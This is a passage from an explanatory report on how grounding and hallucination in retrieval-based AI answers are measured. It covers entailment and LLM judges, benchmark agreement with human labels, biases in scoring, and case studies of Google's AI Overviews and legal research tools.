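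### Entailment classifiers, fact-checking models and prompted models

The judge that decides whether a passage supports a claim may be an entailment classifier. A passage entails a claim if someone who accepts the passage would conclude that the claim is true. "Customers may return goods within 30 days" entails that a customer can return a kettle on day 20 and refutes the claim that she has 60 days. It is neutral on who pays the postage. Developers train the classifier on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailed, refuted or neutral, so that it learns to predict the label for new pairs. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it had built its service on a model of this type. A grounding score usually merges "refuted" and "neutral" into "unsupported".

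Much of the text used to train entailment models is short, but a policy page can run to thousands of words. SummaC, an early method for checking summaries, therefore compared summary sentences with source sentences and combined the results. Later, developers trained small models specifically to check claims against documents. People had labelled too few examples for this, so MiniCheck was trained on realistic errors written by GPT-4. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* reports that MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost.

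In 2026 several companies released what they call decision models, which choose an answer from a fixed list and attach a probability instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that such models hold the top five places on the main public leaderboard for checking claims against documents. Some have 27 billion parameters, compared with 110 million for one widely used classifier, so specialised checkers are no longer all small.

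An operator can also prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, describes a design in which the model lists disagreements between the answer and its source. For each one, it must quote both texts and state whether the answer contradicts the source or merely adds to it. It can withdraw the objection if the quotes agree. Ordinary code then flags or passes the answer based on the list. Biswas and Vernier built this for Datadog, which sells monitoring software and lets its customers choose to flag only contradictions. For the shop, that setting would not flag the limescale claim, but it would also miss an invented promise to pay the postage if no page mentioned postage.

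The best way to split an answer for scoring depends on the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on four human-labelled sets of summaries, both claim by claim and with the whole summary at once. It used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50 percent for a judge that always gives the same label. AlignScore-large, a classifier with 355 million parameters, averaged 65.2 percent on single claims and 58.3 percent on whole summaries. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, averaging 77.4 percent compared with 73.0 percent on single claims, although the prompts also differed. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to test a judge on the unit of text it will score in live use.

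*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that language models were commonly the judges whose scores correlated best with human judgments. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) later tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra and a specialised decision model called Jev on the same 495 human-labelled claims. Their balanced accuracies were 73.8 and 73.3 percent, too close to tell apart with a sample of this size. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about five cents.

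### How often judges and people agree

Tests of how well a judge detects unsupported claims use labels from people who have read the source documents. In these tests, sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it leaves unflagged. Whether a claim is true doesn't affect its label. As Do Rosario and Atef note, even a true claim counts as unsupported if the document doesn't entail it.

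RAGTruth is a collection of nearly 18,000 answers in which people marked unsupported passages word by word. Six models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral families wrote the answers, which are summaries, replies to questions, and descriptions of businesses based on structured data. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 34.9 percent of the answers in RAGTruth's test set contain at least one marked passage.

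LLM-AggreFact combines claims from RAGTruth and ten other human-labelled datasets. Its test portion has 29,320 claims about news articles, meetings, Wikipedia passages, expert questions and other material. The leaderboard averages the balanced accuracy from the eleven datasets.

FaithBench is deliberately difficult. It uses 75 articles on which automatic judges had often disagreed, each summarised by ten different models. Annotators labelled content "unwanted" if it was unsupported or contradicted the article, "benign" if it was absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" if the case was unclear.

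In mid-November 2026 the best published average on LLM-AggreFact was 79.45 percent, from a decision model called nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, reached 79.51 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 78.5 to 80.5, so the two are effectively tied. GauntletScore checks each claim with two commercial decision models, adds a general-purpose model unless both are confident that the claim is supported, and combines their answers by fixed rules. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells it, but they fixed the system before running the test portion, ran that portion only once, and released the system's label for every claim. In the table below, "Reader A" is one of the two decision models used alone. Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, and its figures are calculated from their counts.

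| Test | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, average of 11 sets | GauntletScore | 77.2% | 81.9% | 79.5% |
| | Reader A | 66.6% | 89.1% | 77.9% |
| RAGTruth claims | GauntletScore | 90.8% | 84.9% | 87.8% |
| | Reader A | 78.9% | 92.7% | 85.8% |
| Expert questions (ExpertQA) | GauntletScore | 59.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| FaithBench | FaithJudge | 81.3% | 86.7% | 84.0% |

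Scores vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On RAGTruth, nimble-v4-max reaches 90.5 percent, but on ExpertQA the six leading published systems all score between 59.0 and 60.6 percent, not far above guessing. A shop can't tell from the leaderboard which of these datasets its own policy questions resemble.

FaithJudge does well on FaithBench partly because its prompt includes, for every summary it judges, the other nine summaries of the same article with the annotators' marks. Without such examples, the same underlying model, o3-mini, scored at most 68.8 percent. The shop could try something similar. Its customers keep asking the same questions about returns, so the judge's prompt could include earlier answers that people have already labelled.

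Higher balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the rate of unsupported claims. People labelled 7.8 percent of the RAGTruth claims in LLM-AggreFact as unsupported. The sensitivities and specificities in the table imply that GauntletScore flagged about 21 percent and Reader A about 13 percent, so GauntletScore's raw rate is further from the human one. GauntletScore catches more unsupported claims, but it also wrongly flags twice as many supported ones, and supported claims are far more common. About a third of its flags are right, compared with nearly half of Reader A's. An operator who wants to stop unsupported claims might still prefer GauntletScore.

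Do Rosario and Atef's comparison shows the same pattern. Jev passed 23.2 percent of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1 percent, a difference too large to put down to chance. But Astra also rejected about 27 percent of the supported claims, against 18 percent for Jev. Overall, Astra called 50 percent of the claims unsupported, Jev 42 percent, and humans 40 percent. Jev's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in this sample, but they wouldn't on the shop's traffic if it contained fewer unsupported claims. Astra's score of 73.8 percent isn't comparable with the leaderboard's 79.5, because Jev scores 78.7 on the leaderboard and only 73.3 on these 495 claims.

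The prompt given to the model that checks the answers can also change the measured rate. Biswas and Vernier used GPT-4o to check RAGTruth's test answers, once with their own prompt and once with another company's. With their prompt, GPT-4o caught 83 percent of the hallucinated answers, and 79 percent of its flags were right. With the other, it caught 68 percent, and 91 percent of its flags were right. Since people had marked 34.9 percent of the answers as hallucinated, GPT-4o would have flagged about 37 percent with the first prompt and about 26 percent with the second, a drop of almost a third for the same answers.

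Both prompts scored higher on another test, HaluBench, than on RAGTruth, by a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right. A language model created HaluBench's faulty answers by altering correct ones, whereas RAGTruth's arose naturally, as the shop's would. A judge that a supplier has tested only on artificial errors may therefore do worse in live use.

Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. For *FACTUM* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether cited sources supported 100 statements. On this narrow task, the model agreed with the people nearly as much as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.71).

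In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined cases where GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the label in two older sets of news summaries. When both models contradicted the label, two new adjudicators sided with the models in 71 percent of cases on one set and 87 percent on the other. Gemini's accuracy on the first set rose from 87.7 to 96.2 percent under the new labels. The true gains are probably smaller, because the adjudicators, who were among the paper's authors, saw the models' explanations before deciding and may have been swayed by them. They also reviewed only disagreements, so they missed any mistake that the models shared with the original label.

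### Why scores come out too high or too low

Many of a judge's mistakes have a systematic cause and push the score in one direction, whereas random mistakes on different kinds of claim might partly cancel out.

A claim that requires inference tends to lower the score. In the kettle answer, "within a week" follows from "five working days" only if you count the weekend, and a strict judge may reject it. Hobbs and Hinson found this problem on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims with their cited sources. GauntletScore accepted only 71 percent of the supported claims, while Reader A accepted 88 percent. In a sample of 30 errors, GauntletScore's own mistakes came mostly from rejecting fair paraphrases or objecting to trivial missing details, although AI agents read that sample. A judge lenient enough to accept any plausible conclusion may also accept "you'll have the money by Friday", even though that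 depends on when the parcel arrives.

Missing evidence also lowers the score. If the assistant read a whole policy page but the judge receives only the first half, claims based on the second half look unsupported. Evidence may be spread over several documents. Suppose one page lists kettles as electrical goods and another gives electrical goods a two-year warranty. Neither page alone supports a two-year warranty for kettles, so a program that keeps only the best single passage will reject that claim. Giving the judge all the passages together solves this but makes the text longer, and judges seem to do worse on long texts. Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80.2 percent for documents under 200 words and 74.7 percent for those of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets also changed with length, which may explain part of the drop.

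Long answers that are mostly right can score too high. One of the sets in LLM-AggreFact pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and 57 of the summaries contain an unsupported claim. Reader A, which read each summary as a whole, caught 21 of these, while GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore corrected 15 of Reader A's mistakes on this set, eight of them because it checked the sentences one at a time. Most of the errors Reader A missed were single details, such as a wrong time, a wrong quantity, or two sides swapped.

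Hobbs and Hinson also blame fluency, arguing that well-written text makes readers assume somebody has done the work. The same may be true of automatic judges, but none of these tests varied a text's fluency while holding its support constant. Tamber and colleagues' results fit this idea: with one prompt, o3-mini scored 82.6 percent on summaries by older, weaker models and 63.3 percent on FaithBench, where newer models wrote the summaries. However, FaithBench deliberately uses articles that had confused automatic judges, so the gap would exist even if fluency had no effect.

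Mismatched units and dates are a particular problem in short answers, where they usually lower the score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* reported a grounding score of 66.9 percent on only 50 questions about global statistics, and a typical answer contained two or three claims. One figure from a different year or in a different unit therefore lowered an answer's score by a third or a half. In a ten-claim answer, it would have lowered the score by a tenth.

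Requiring numbers to match exactly can reject more supported claims than unsupported ones. GauntletScore compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source, and on LLM-AggreFact this check correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations* suggests accepting figures that are close enough. That might suit population statistics, but it would be risky for the shop, where 30 days and 31 days are close but only one is the rule. Converting units before comparing numbers, so that 1.7 litres matches 1,700 millilitres, would be safer.

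Common knowledge can affect the score in either direction. A strict judge rejects the limescale claim because no policy page mentions it, so the score understates how much of the answer is true. A language model used as the judge may accept the claim because of its training data, so the score overstates how much the documents support. FaithJudge did both, flagging 34 of the 84 FaithBench summaries labelled "benign" and passing the other 50.

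How evaluators treat common knowledge can change a published rate considerably. Annotators labeled 53 percent of FaithBench's 750 summaries as containing unwanted content. Including benign cases raises the share to 64 percent, and including questionable ones as well raises it to 73 percent. These shares are high because the articles were difficult, but evaluators also have to decide which cases to count when they score ordinary answers.

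Such biases can also change how systems rank if one model paraphrases or adds background more than another. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, publishes a leaderboard that uses its own classifier to check summaries by many models. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, compared the leaderboard's ranking of ten models with a ranking based on all the human labels in FaithBench. The leaderboard ranked 16 of the 45 pairs in the opposite order from the human labels, and FaithJudge did so for six.

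In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent on Vectara's leaderboard, while the much older GPT-4.1 had 5.6 percent. The raw rates are consistent with two explanations: newer models may add more unsupported material to their summaries, or they may paraphrase in ways that the classifier rejects.

Changing the judge can also change an experiment's conclusion. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used several automatic judges to measure how many unsupported statements remained after a repair step. The judges agreed poorly with one another, and the measured improvement depended heavily on which judge was used. The earlier step that selected answers for repair had missed 203 answers that people had marked.

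### How a poor reference label inflates accuracy

A judge can seem accurate because the labels used to test it are wrong in ways that favor it. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) documents this problem for detectors that look for false answers to short factual questions, mostly by using signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote them. These detectors assess whether an answer is true, not whether source documents support it, but the same problem could affect tests of grounding scores.

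Many researchers had tested such detectors with labels from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that its inventor designed for summaries. The version in question finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order. It then calculates

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference),

and the researchers labelled an answer as a hallucination if the result was below 0.3.

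Suppose the reference answer to a question about returns is "30 days". The assistant replies, "You have 30 days from delivery to send the kettle back to us." The reply is correct, but it has 13 words and shares two with the reference, so it scores 4 ÷ 15 = 0.27 and counts as a hallucination. The false answer "60 days" shares one of its two words with the reference, so it scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

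ROUGE tends to label long answers as hallucinations. In one test, answers of more than 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. A detector that only reacts to length will match these labels and appear accurate. Several detectors followed length closely. The correlation between length and one detector, Eigenscore, was 0.89 for answers from the model Mistral.

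*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE and a language model judge with human labels on 200 answers, each assessed by three people. Only 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations were wrong according to the people, compared with 74 percent of those the language model marked. Both methods caught 96 percent of the wrong answers. The sample favoured answers on which ROUGE and the language model disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary answers, but they do indicate that the language model's labels are closer to human judgement.

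The detectors were then retested with labels from the language model. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell most for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model gave its own words. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, perplexity's AUROC dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9 percent drop, but it divides the difference by the lower figure; dividing by the starting figure gives 31 percent. The detector's lead over chance, which is a more informative measure, shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, so about three quarters of its apparent skill came from the earlier labels.

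One detector, based on entropy (another measure of uncertainty), scored higher when the labels changed. Its average across three sets of questions rose from 0.547 to 0.617 on answers by Llama. A poor label can therefore also understate a detector's performance and reverse comparisons between methods. The replacement labels have weaknesses too, since they come from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and count refusals as hallucinations.

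The researchers also repeated sentences in the answers without adding information. With ROUGE labels, four repetitions raised the AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964. Length also had some real predictive value, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Even with the better labels, the length of a single answer from Mistral gave an average AUROC of 0.693 when the prompt included five examples, practically the same as Eigenscore's 0.694. If a supplier offers the shop a detector, the shop can therefore use its own human-labelled answers to check whether the detector does any better than a word count.

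## How well support by sources tracks truth

Suppose the shop had a judge that never made a mistake about support. It would put every claim in the right row of the four-case table, but the shop still wouldn't know how many claims were false, because both rows can contain false claims. The missing information is f₁, the share of supported claims that are false, and f₂, the share of unsupported claims that are false. With S again as the supported share, a perfect judge of support detects false claims with

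sensitivity = (1 − S) × f₂ ÷ [S × f₁ + (1 − S) × f₂]

specificity = S × (1 − f₁) ÷ [S × (1 − f₁) + (1 − S) × (1 − f₂)].

In the earlier illustration, the documents supported 80 percent of claims, and 5 percent of the supported claims and 10 percent of the unsupported ones were false. The perfect judge would flag two of every six false claims (33 percent) and leave 76 of every 94 true ones unflagged (81 percent). A better judge of support couldn't improve on this, since this one makes no mistakes. If supported and unsupported claims were false at the same rate (f₁ = f₂), a flag would carry no information about truth.

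Real systems can do worse. Fadeeva and colleagues found that 91.0 percent of Llama 3B Instruct's claims were true but 37.3 percent were supported. At those rates, even a perfect judge of support would flag at least 59 percent of the true claims.

### Fewer errors and less support in AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short answers written by a language model. They appear above Google's search results and link to web pages as sources. In April 2026 The New York Times published an analysis of them by Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building AI models. The Miami Herald also ran the article, under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA in October 2025, when Google's model Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3.

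The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent. Among the correct answers, however, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent. Multiplying the two gives the correct but unsupported answers as a share of all answers:

- October: 0.85 × 0.37 = 31 percent
- February: 0.91 × 0.56 = 51 percent

An operator who tracked only support would have concluded that the system was getting worse, although the share of wrong answers had fallen from 15 to 9 percent. The article doesn't say how many wrong answers lacked support, but the unsupported share of all answers must have risen. Even if every wrong answer lacked support in October and none did in February, that share would still have risen from 46 to 51 percent.

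*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that Oumi could compare the two models on only 158 questions, the ones for which it had reliably obtained overviews and sources both times. On these questions, 37 percent of Gemini 2's overviews and 56 percent of Gemini 3's were correct but contained an unsupported claim. The newspaper's two figures therefore seem to be shares of all answers, not just the correct ones, so they do not need to be multiplied. In the larger February sample of 1,609 overviews, 842 (52 percent) were correct but not fully supported.

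On any of these readings, the share of correct but unsupported answers rose from 31 or 37 percent to between 51 and 56 percent. A rise of 19 percentage points is too large to put down to chance, even with 158 questions. The evidence that errors fell on the same questions is weaker, because the drop in wrong answers from 11 to 6 percent amounts to only about eight answers.

Oumi's two measurements also covered different parts of each overview. To measure correctness, it had GPT-5 compare the overview with SimpleQA's single-fact reference answer. To measure support, it had its own judge, HallOumi++, check every claim in the overview, about three on average. An overview that gave the right year and added one unsupported detail counted as correct but unsupported. *Orbit AI* notes that responses in business question answering can likewise contain the expected answer along with unsupported claims.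 Some of the added details may be false, so the 9 percent error rate applies only to the fact the user asked for. The share of false claims could have risen or fallen between the two models.

Support was somewhat related to correctness. In the February sample of 4,876 claims, about half of the claims in wrong overviews were unsupported, compared with just under a third of those in correct ones. But correct overviews were so much more common that they contained about 88% of the unsupported claims. An operator who treated each unsupported claim as a sign of a wrong answer would usually have been mistaken.

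Oumi checked its judges by hand on a small sample. On 25 accurate overviews, according to Webb, HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3 percent false negatives. At three claims per overview, that is roughly two mistakes in 75 claims. Mistakes at this rate could shift the share of overviews with an unsupported claim by at most about nine percentage points, less than half of the observed rise. But the sample contained no wrong overviews, so it doesn't show how well the judge works on those.

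Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and Webb's article invites readers to try it. Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when it published the findings, so outsiders couldn't repeat the measurement with the same judge.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect reference answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Webb replies to the first objection that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on a smaller version that Google has fact-checked. The second objection is harder to answer because, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA favours tricky questions that at least one AI model had failed, and OpenAI designed it for models without internet access. The 9 percent is therefore a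 poor estimate of the error rate for ordinary searches. This matters less when comparing October with February, because both models answered the same questions.

### The same claim with different evidence

Two other 2026 studies measured support in AI Overviews and found very different rates. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April, of which 7,583 produced an overview. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, searched for 3,611 health questions in September and analysed 3,474 overviews.

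| Study | Searches | Text that the judge compared with each claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | SimpleQA questions | The passage that Google's link pointed to | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all the cited pages, except social media | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Full text of the pages cited for that statement | 47%, or 57% after correcting for the judge's mistakes |

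The searches and judges differed, so the choice of text explains only part of the gap, and perhaps not the largest part. But the choice of text would matter even if the judges were perfect. If a linked passage gives the year a museum opened and the next paragraph names its founder, the page supports a claim about the founder but the passage doesn't. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used text outside the linked passages, or sources that Google doesn't show.

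Sometimes a judge marks a correct claim as unsupported because the cited page has changed since the answer was written. In the category that Xu and colleagues call Climate, the cited pages supported only 48 percent of claims. Most of these searches were about the weather, and Google took the temperatures and forecasts from live data. The numbers had changed by the time the researchers downloaded the cited pages, often hours or days later. A perfect judge would flag those claims even if every temperature had been right when the user read it. The shop would have the same problem if it compared yesterday's answers about stock or prices with today's pages, so it should save the source passages with each answer.

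Missing pages can also make supported claims look unsupported. Xu and colleagues did not download social media posts, and about 60 percent of the claims they labelled as contradicted or unmentioned came from overviews that cited at least one such post. If the missing posts supported all of those claims, the overall share of claims without support would fall from 11.0 to 5.3 percent.

Agnoli and colleagues then compared support with the quality of the answers. Physicians had written criteria for each question, such as facts to include and mistakes to avoid, and GPT-4.1 graded each overview against them. The rank correlation between an overview's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01 (95 percent interval −0.02 to 0.05), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews with no sources earned 40.4 percent of the available points, compared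 with 39.2 percent for those with sources.

This is weaker evidence that support is unrelated to truth than it sounds, because the score also penalizes missing content. Missing content accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and false statements for only 11 percent, so an overview could score badly without containing anything false. The support shares were also noisy, since they rested on about four statements per overview and on a judge that was stricter than people. Such noise weakens any correlation. Among shorter questions, the correlation was still very small, at 0.06.

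For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews made at least one. Finding that those overviews had as much support from their sources as the others would be better evidence against using support to find errors.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may write mainly from its training, or that the system may write the answer first and then look for matching sources. Their data can't show which explanation is right. In either case, changing the links could change the grounding score even if the answer stayed the same.

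### False claims that a source supports

When someone asked Google in what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. According to the Miami Herald article, the overview linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A judge that looks for any supporting passage would accept 1987. Xu and colleagues put claims whose sources disagree in a separate category, which made up 1.4 percent of the claims in their study.

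For another search, the overview claimed that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member. A support judge would catch this error because the source contradicts the answer, but it can't catch an error that also appears in the source.

A source may also be deliberately false. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a blog post claiming to have won an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google named him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. The post fully supported the claim, even though the claim was false. Google responded that most examples of this kind are searches people wouldn't make.

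More credible sources would reduce f₁, but they wouldn't necessarily raise the grounding score. Xu and colleagues rated the credibility of the websites that the overviews cited and found it largely independent of whether the pages supported the claims. A high grounding score is poor evidence that the sources are credible, so an operator has to check the sources separately.

Legal research tools can give wrong answers even when every source is a genuine court decision. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial tools that lawyers use to find cases and statutes. Their makers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. The researchers put 202 questions to the tools in spring 2024, graded the answers by hand, and found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of them, depending on the tool.

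"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" defines a hallucination as an answer that is incorrect or "misgrounded". A misgrounded answer is correct, but it misinterprets the source it cites or cites one that doesn't apply. For example, an answer could rightly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Because the definition includes some correct answers, the hallucination rate can exceed the share of answers that are false.

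Magesh and colleagues also define grounding more strictly than is usual in computer science. If the search returns a decision from the wrong state and the answer follows it faithfully, an ordinary grounding score would be high. They would call the answer misgrounded at best, because a lawyer can't rely on that decision.

In a trial before the main study, the tool Lexis+ AI answered a question about the legal standard for abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that described *Casey* and that no court had overturned. A grader that compared the answer only with *Reynolds* could find it fully supported, because the decision that made the answer false was in another document.

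Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave the same outdated standard, but the articles it cited discussed the overruling. A grounding check against those articles would have flagged the answer. So the same false statement can pass or fail the check depending on which source the search finds.

Whether a claim counts as supported can also depend on how much of the source the grounding judge is given. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land as if it were still in force, and cited the court decision that had struck it down. Because the decision describes the law before rejecting it, a grounding judge would find support for the claim if given only the description, but not if given the whole decision.

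Inapplicable sources contributed to 38 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34 percent of Ask Practical Law AI's, and 23 percent of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Reasoning errors, which often involved misreading a relevant source, contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's. A support judge is better at catching a misread source than an inapplicable one, so it would probably have caught a larger share of Westlaw's errors than of Lexis+ AI's. However, the causes overlap, and the number of errors the judge would have missed can't be determined from the counts.

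These tools have changed since 2024, but similar errors remain. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examined 16 cases in which Westlaw AI incorrectly answered that a state lets employers make voluntary contributions to reduce the rates they pay. For Alabama and Florida, it cited real regulations that only explained how to protest or appeal a rate. For Virginia, it noted that the statutes didn't mention the deadline in question but still answered that the rule existed.

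A program that checks only whether a citation exists would pass the Alabama and Florida answers. A careful support judge should reject them, because the regulations don't authorise any contributions. These answers are therefore less of a problem for a support measure than the *Casey* answer, which even a perfect judge would pass.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of court cases in which hallucinated AI output played a part. Of its 2,203 entries, 1,264 date from 2026. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tracker can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, and courts may have become better at noticing mistakes.

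*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter test than support. The evaluator would check whether the source is still good law and permits the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the case. The shop could use a simpler version by recording which dates, countries and products each policy page covers. If it cut the return period on Monday, the old page would support only claims about orders placed before Monday. The test would still depend on somebody entering the right dates.

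### Graders that search the web

A judge can search the web for each claim, instead of relying only on the passages that the assistant retrieved, and label the claim true or false. It can then accept the shop's advice about limescale, which no policy page mentions, and reject an outdated legal standard if it finds the later decision.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, a grader found errors in 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7 percent of o3's. OpenAI also used o3 itself, with web access, to grade answers to questions from public test sets. It listed the claims in each answer and marked them true, false or unsure in batches of ten. On these questions, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, compared with just over a third as many on the ChatGPT prompts. Both tests favour the newer model,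 but the size of the improvement depends on the questions.

People agreed with the first of these graders on only 75 percent of claims. OpenAI still took the result as a reason to trust the grader, because when they disagreed, the grader had caught more of the real errors.

The argument has some merit, because human labels are not always right. A person with a few minutes per claim may well miss a mistake that an automated grader finds by opening many pages. If the grader is right in most disagreements, its 75 percent agreement with human labels understates its accuracy.

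But the 75 percent agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the claims. No model in OpenAI's chart has an error rate above 12.9 percent, so if the claims were a random sample from those models, the grader would have flagged at most about 13 in every 100. At least 12 of the 25 disagreements per 100 claims would then be claims that people flagged and the grader passed. OpenAI's conclusion would be hard to sustain unless many of those human flags were mistakes. It seems more likely that the sample contained an unusually large number of flagged claims, in which case the 75 percent doesn't apply to ordinary claims.

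Inspecting disagreements also can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed. Suppose a grader and a person each check 1,000 claims, with the invented results below.

| Verdicts | Claims | Actually false |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 30 | 30 |
| Only the grader flags | 50 | 40 |
| Only the person flags | 20 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 900 | 40 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 120 |

A reviewer who inspects the 70 disagreements finds that the grader alone caught 40 real errors and the person alone caught 10. With the 30 that both flagged, there are 80 known errors, and the grader caught 70 of them, or 88 percent. Its raw rate of 8 percent also matches the known error rate. But both missed some errors. The true error rate is 12 percent, and the grader caught only 58 percent of all errors. The reviewer was right that the grader outperformed the person, but that doesn't make it accurate enough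 to estimate the error rate.

The method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they never caught can also estimate how many errors the grader and the person both missed. In the example, the grader caught 70 real errors and the person caught 40, including 30 that both caught. If they missed errors independently, the total would be about 70 × 40 ÷ 30 = 93. That is closer to the true total of 120 than the 80 they caught between them, but it is still well short because the two tend to miss the same errors. To estimate how many remain, somebody has to check a random sample of the claims that both passed, preferably with better evidence than either had.

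Graders and people who check their work on the web are likely to miss some of the same errors. Someone checking the date of the Marley museum may open the same Wikipedia page as the grader and accept the same wrong year. The model that wrote the answer may have used that page too, since the GPT-5 evaluation on production-like prompts allowed browsing. When a false page misleads both the model and the grader, the error isn't counted in the measured rate.

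A grader can also miss false statements when it extracts claims from an answer. OpenAI's validation could not detect this, because its reviewers assessed only claims that the grader had extracted. Xu and colleagues tested extraction in their own system on 100 overviews and found that it missed about 17 percent of the facts. If the missed facts are as accurate as the others, the claim-level error rate stays the same, but the measured share of answers with an error is too low.

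OpenAI's grader flagged only 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than one in 20 of the correct ones. The figures don't set a similar limit on how many false claims it passed. The grader's comparison between models is therefore more trustworthy than its absolute rates, provided it misses a similar share of each model's errors.

A grader that searches the web may add little for the shop. It can confirm that vinegar removes limescale, but the only public evidence about free delivery to the islands may be the shop's own outdated page. To label the delivery claim correctly, the grader would need the current rules or records of what customers paid.

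### Where support is a fair stand-in for truth

If almost all supported claims are true and almost all unsupported claims are false, then f₁ is close to 0, f₂ is close to 1, and the share of claims that are unsupported is close to the share that are false. Summaries of a supplied document come closest to this case. When a user asks what a contract or a set of meeting notes contains, the document settles the answer, even if it is wrong about the world. The main exception is a correct fact that the summary adds from background knowledge and the document doesn't mention.

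Support by sources can also track truth closely when an assistant answers from a company's own policies, if someone keeps the pages current and the model rarely adds anything. Some claims on policy pages are true because the company honours them. For example, if a shop's delivery page promises free delivery to the islands and the shop honours whatever the page promises, delivery there is free until somebody changes the page.

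Suppose the pages support 95 percent of the shop's claims, and 1 percent of supported claims and 60 percent of unsupported claims are false. The unsupported share is then 5 percent and the true error rate is 4 percent. A perfect judge of support would flag 76 percent of the false claims and 2 percent of the true ones. If the pages then went out of date and 10 percent of supported claims became false, the true error rate would rise to 12.5 percent, but the unsupported share would stay at 5 percent. The same judge would then flag only 24 percent of the false claims.

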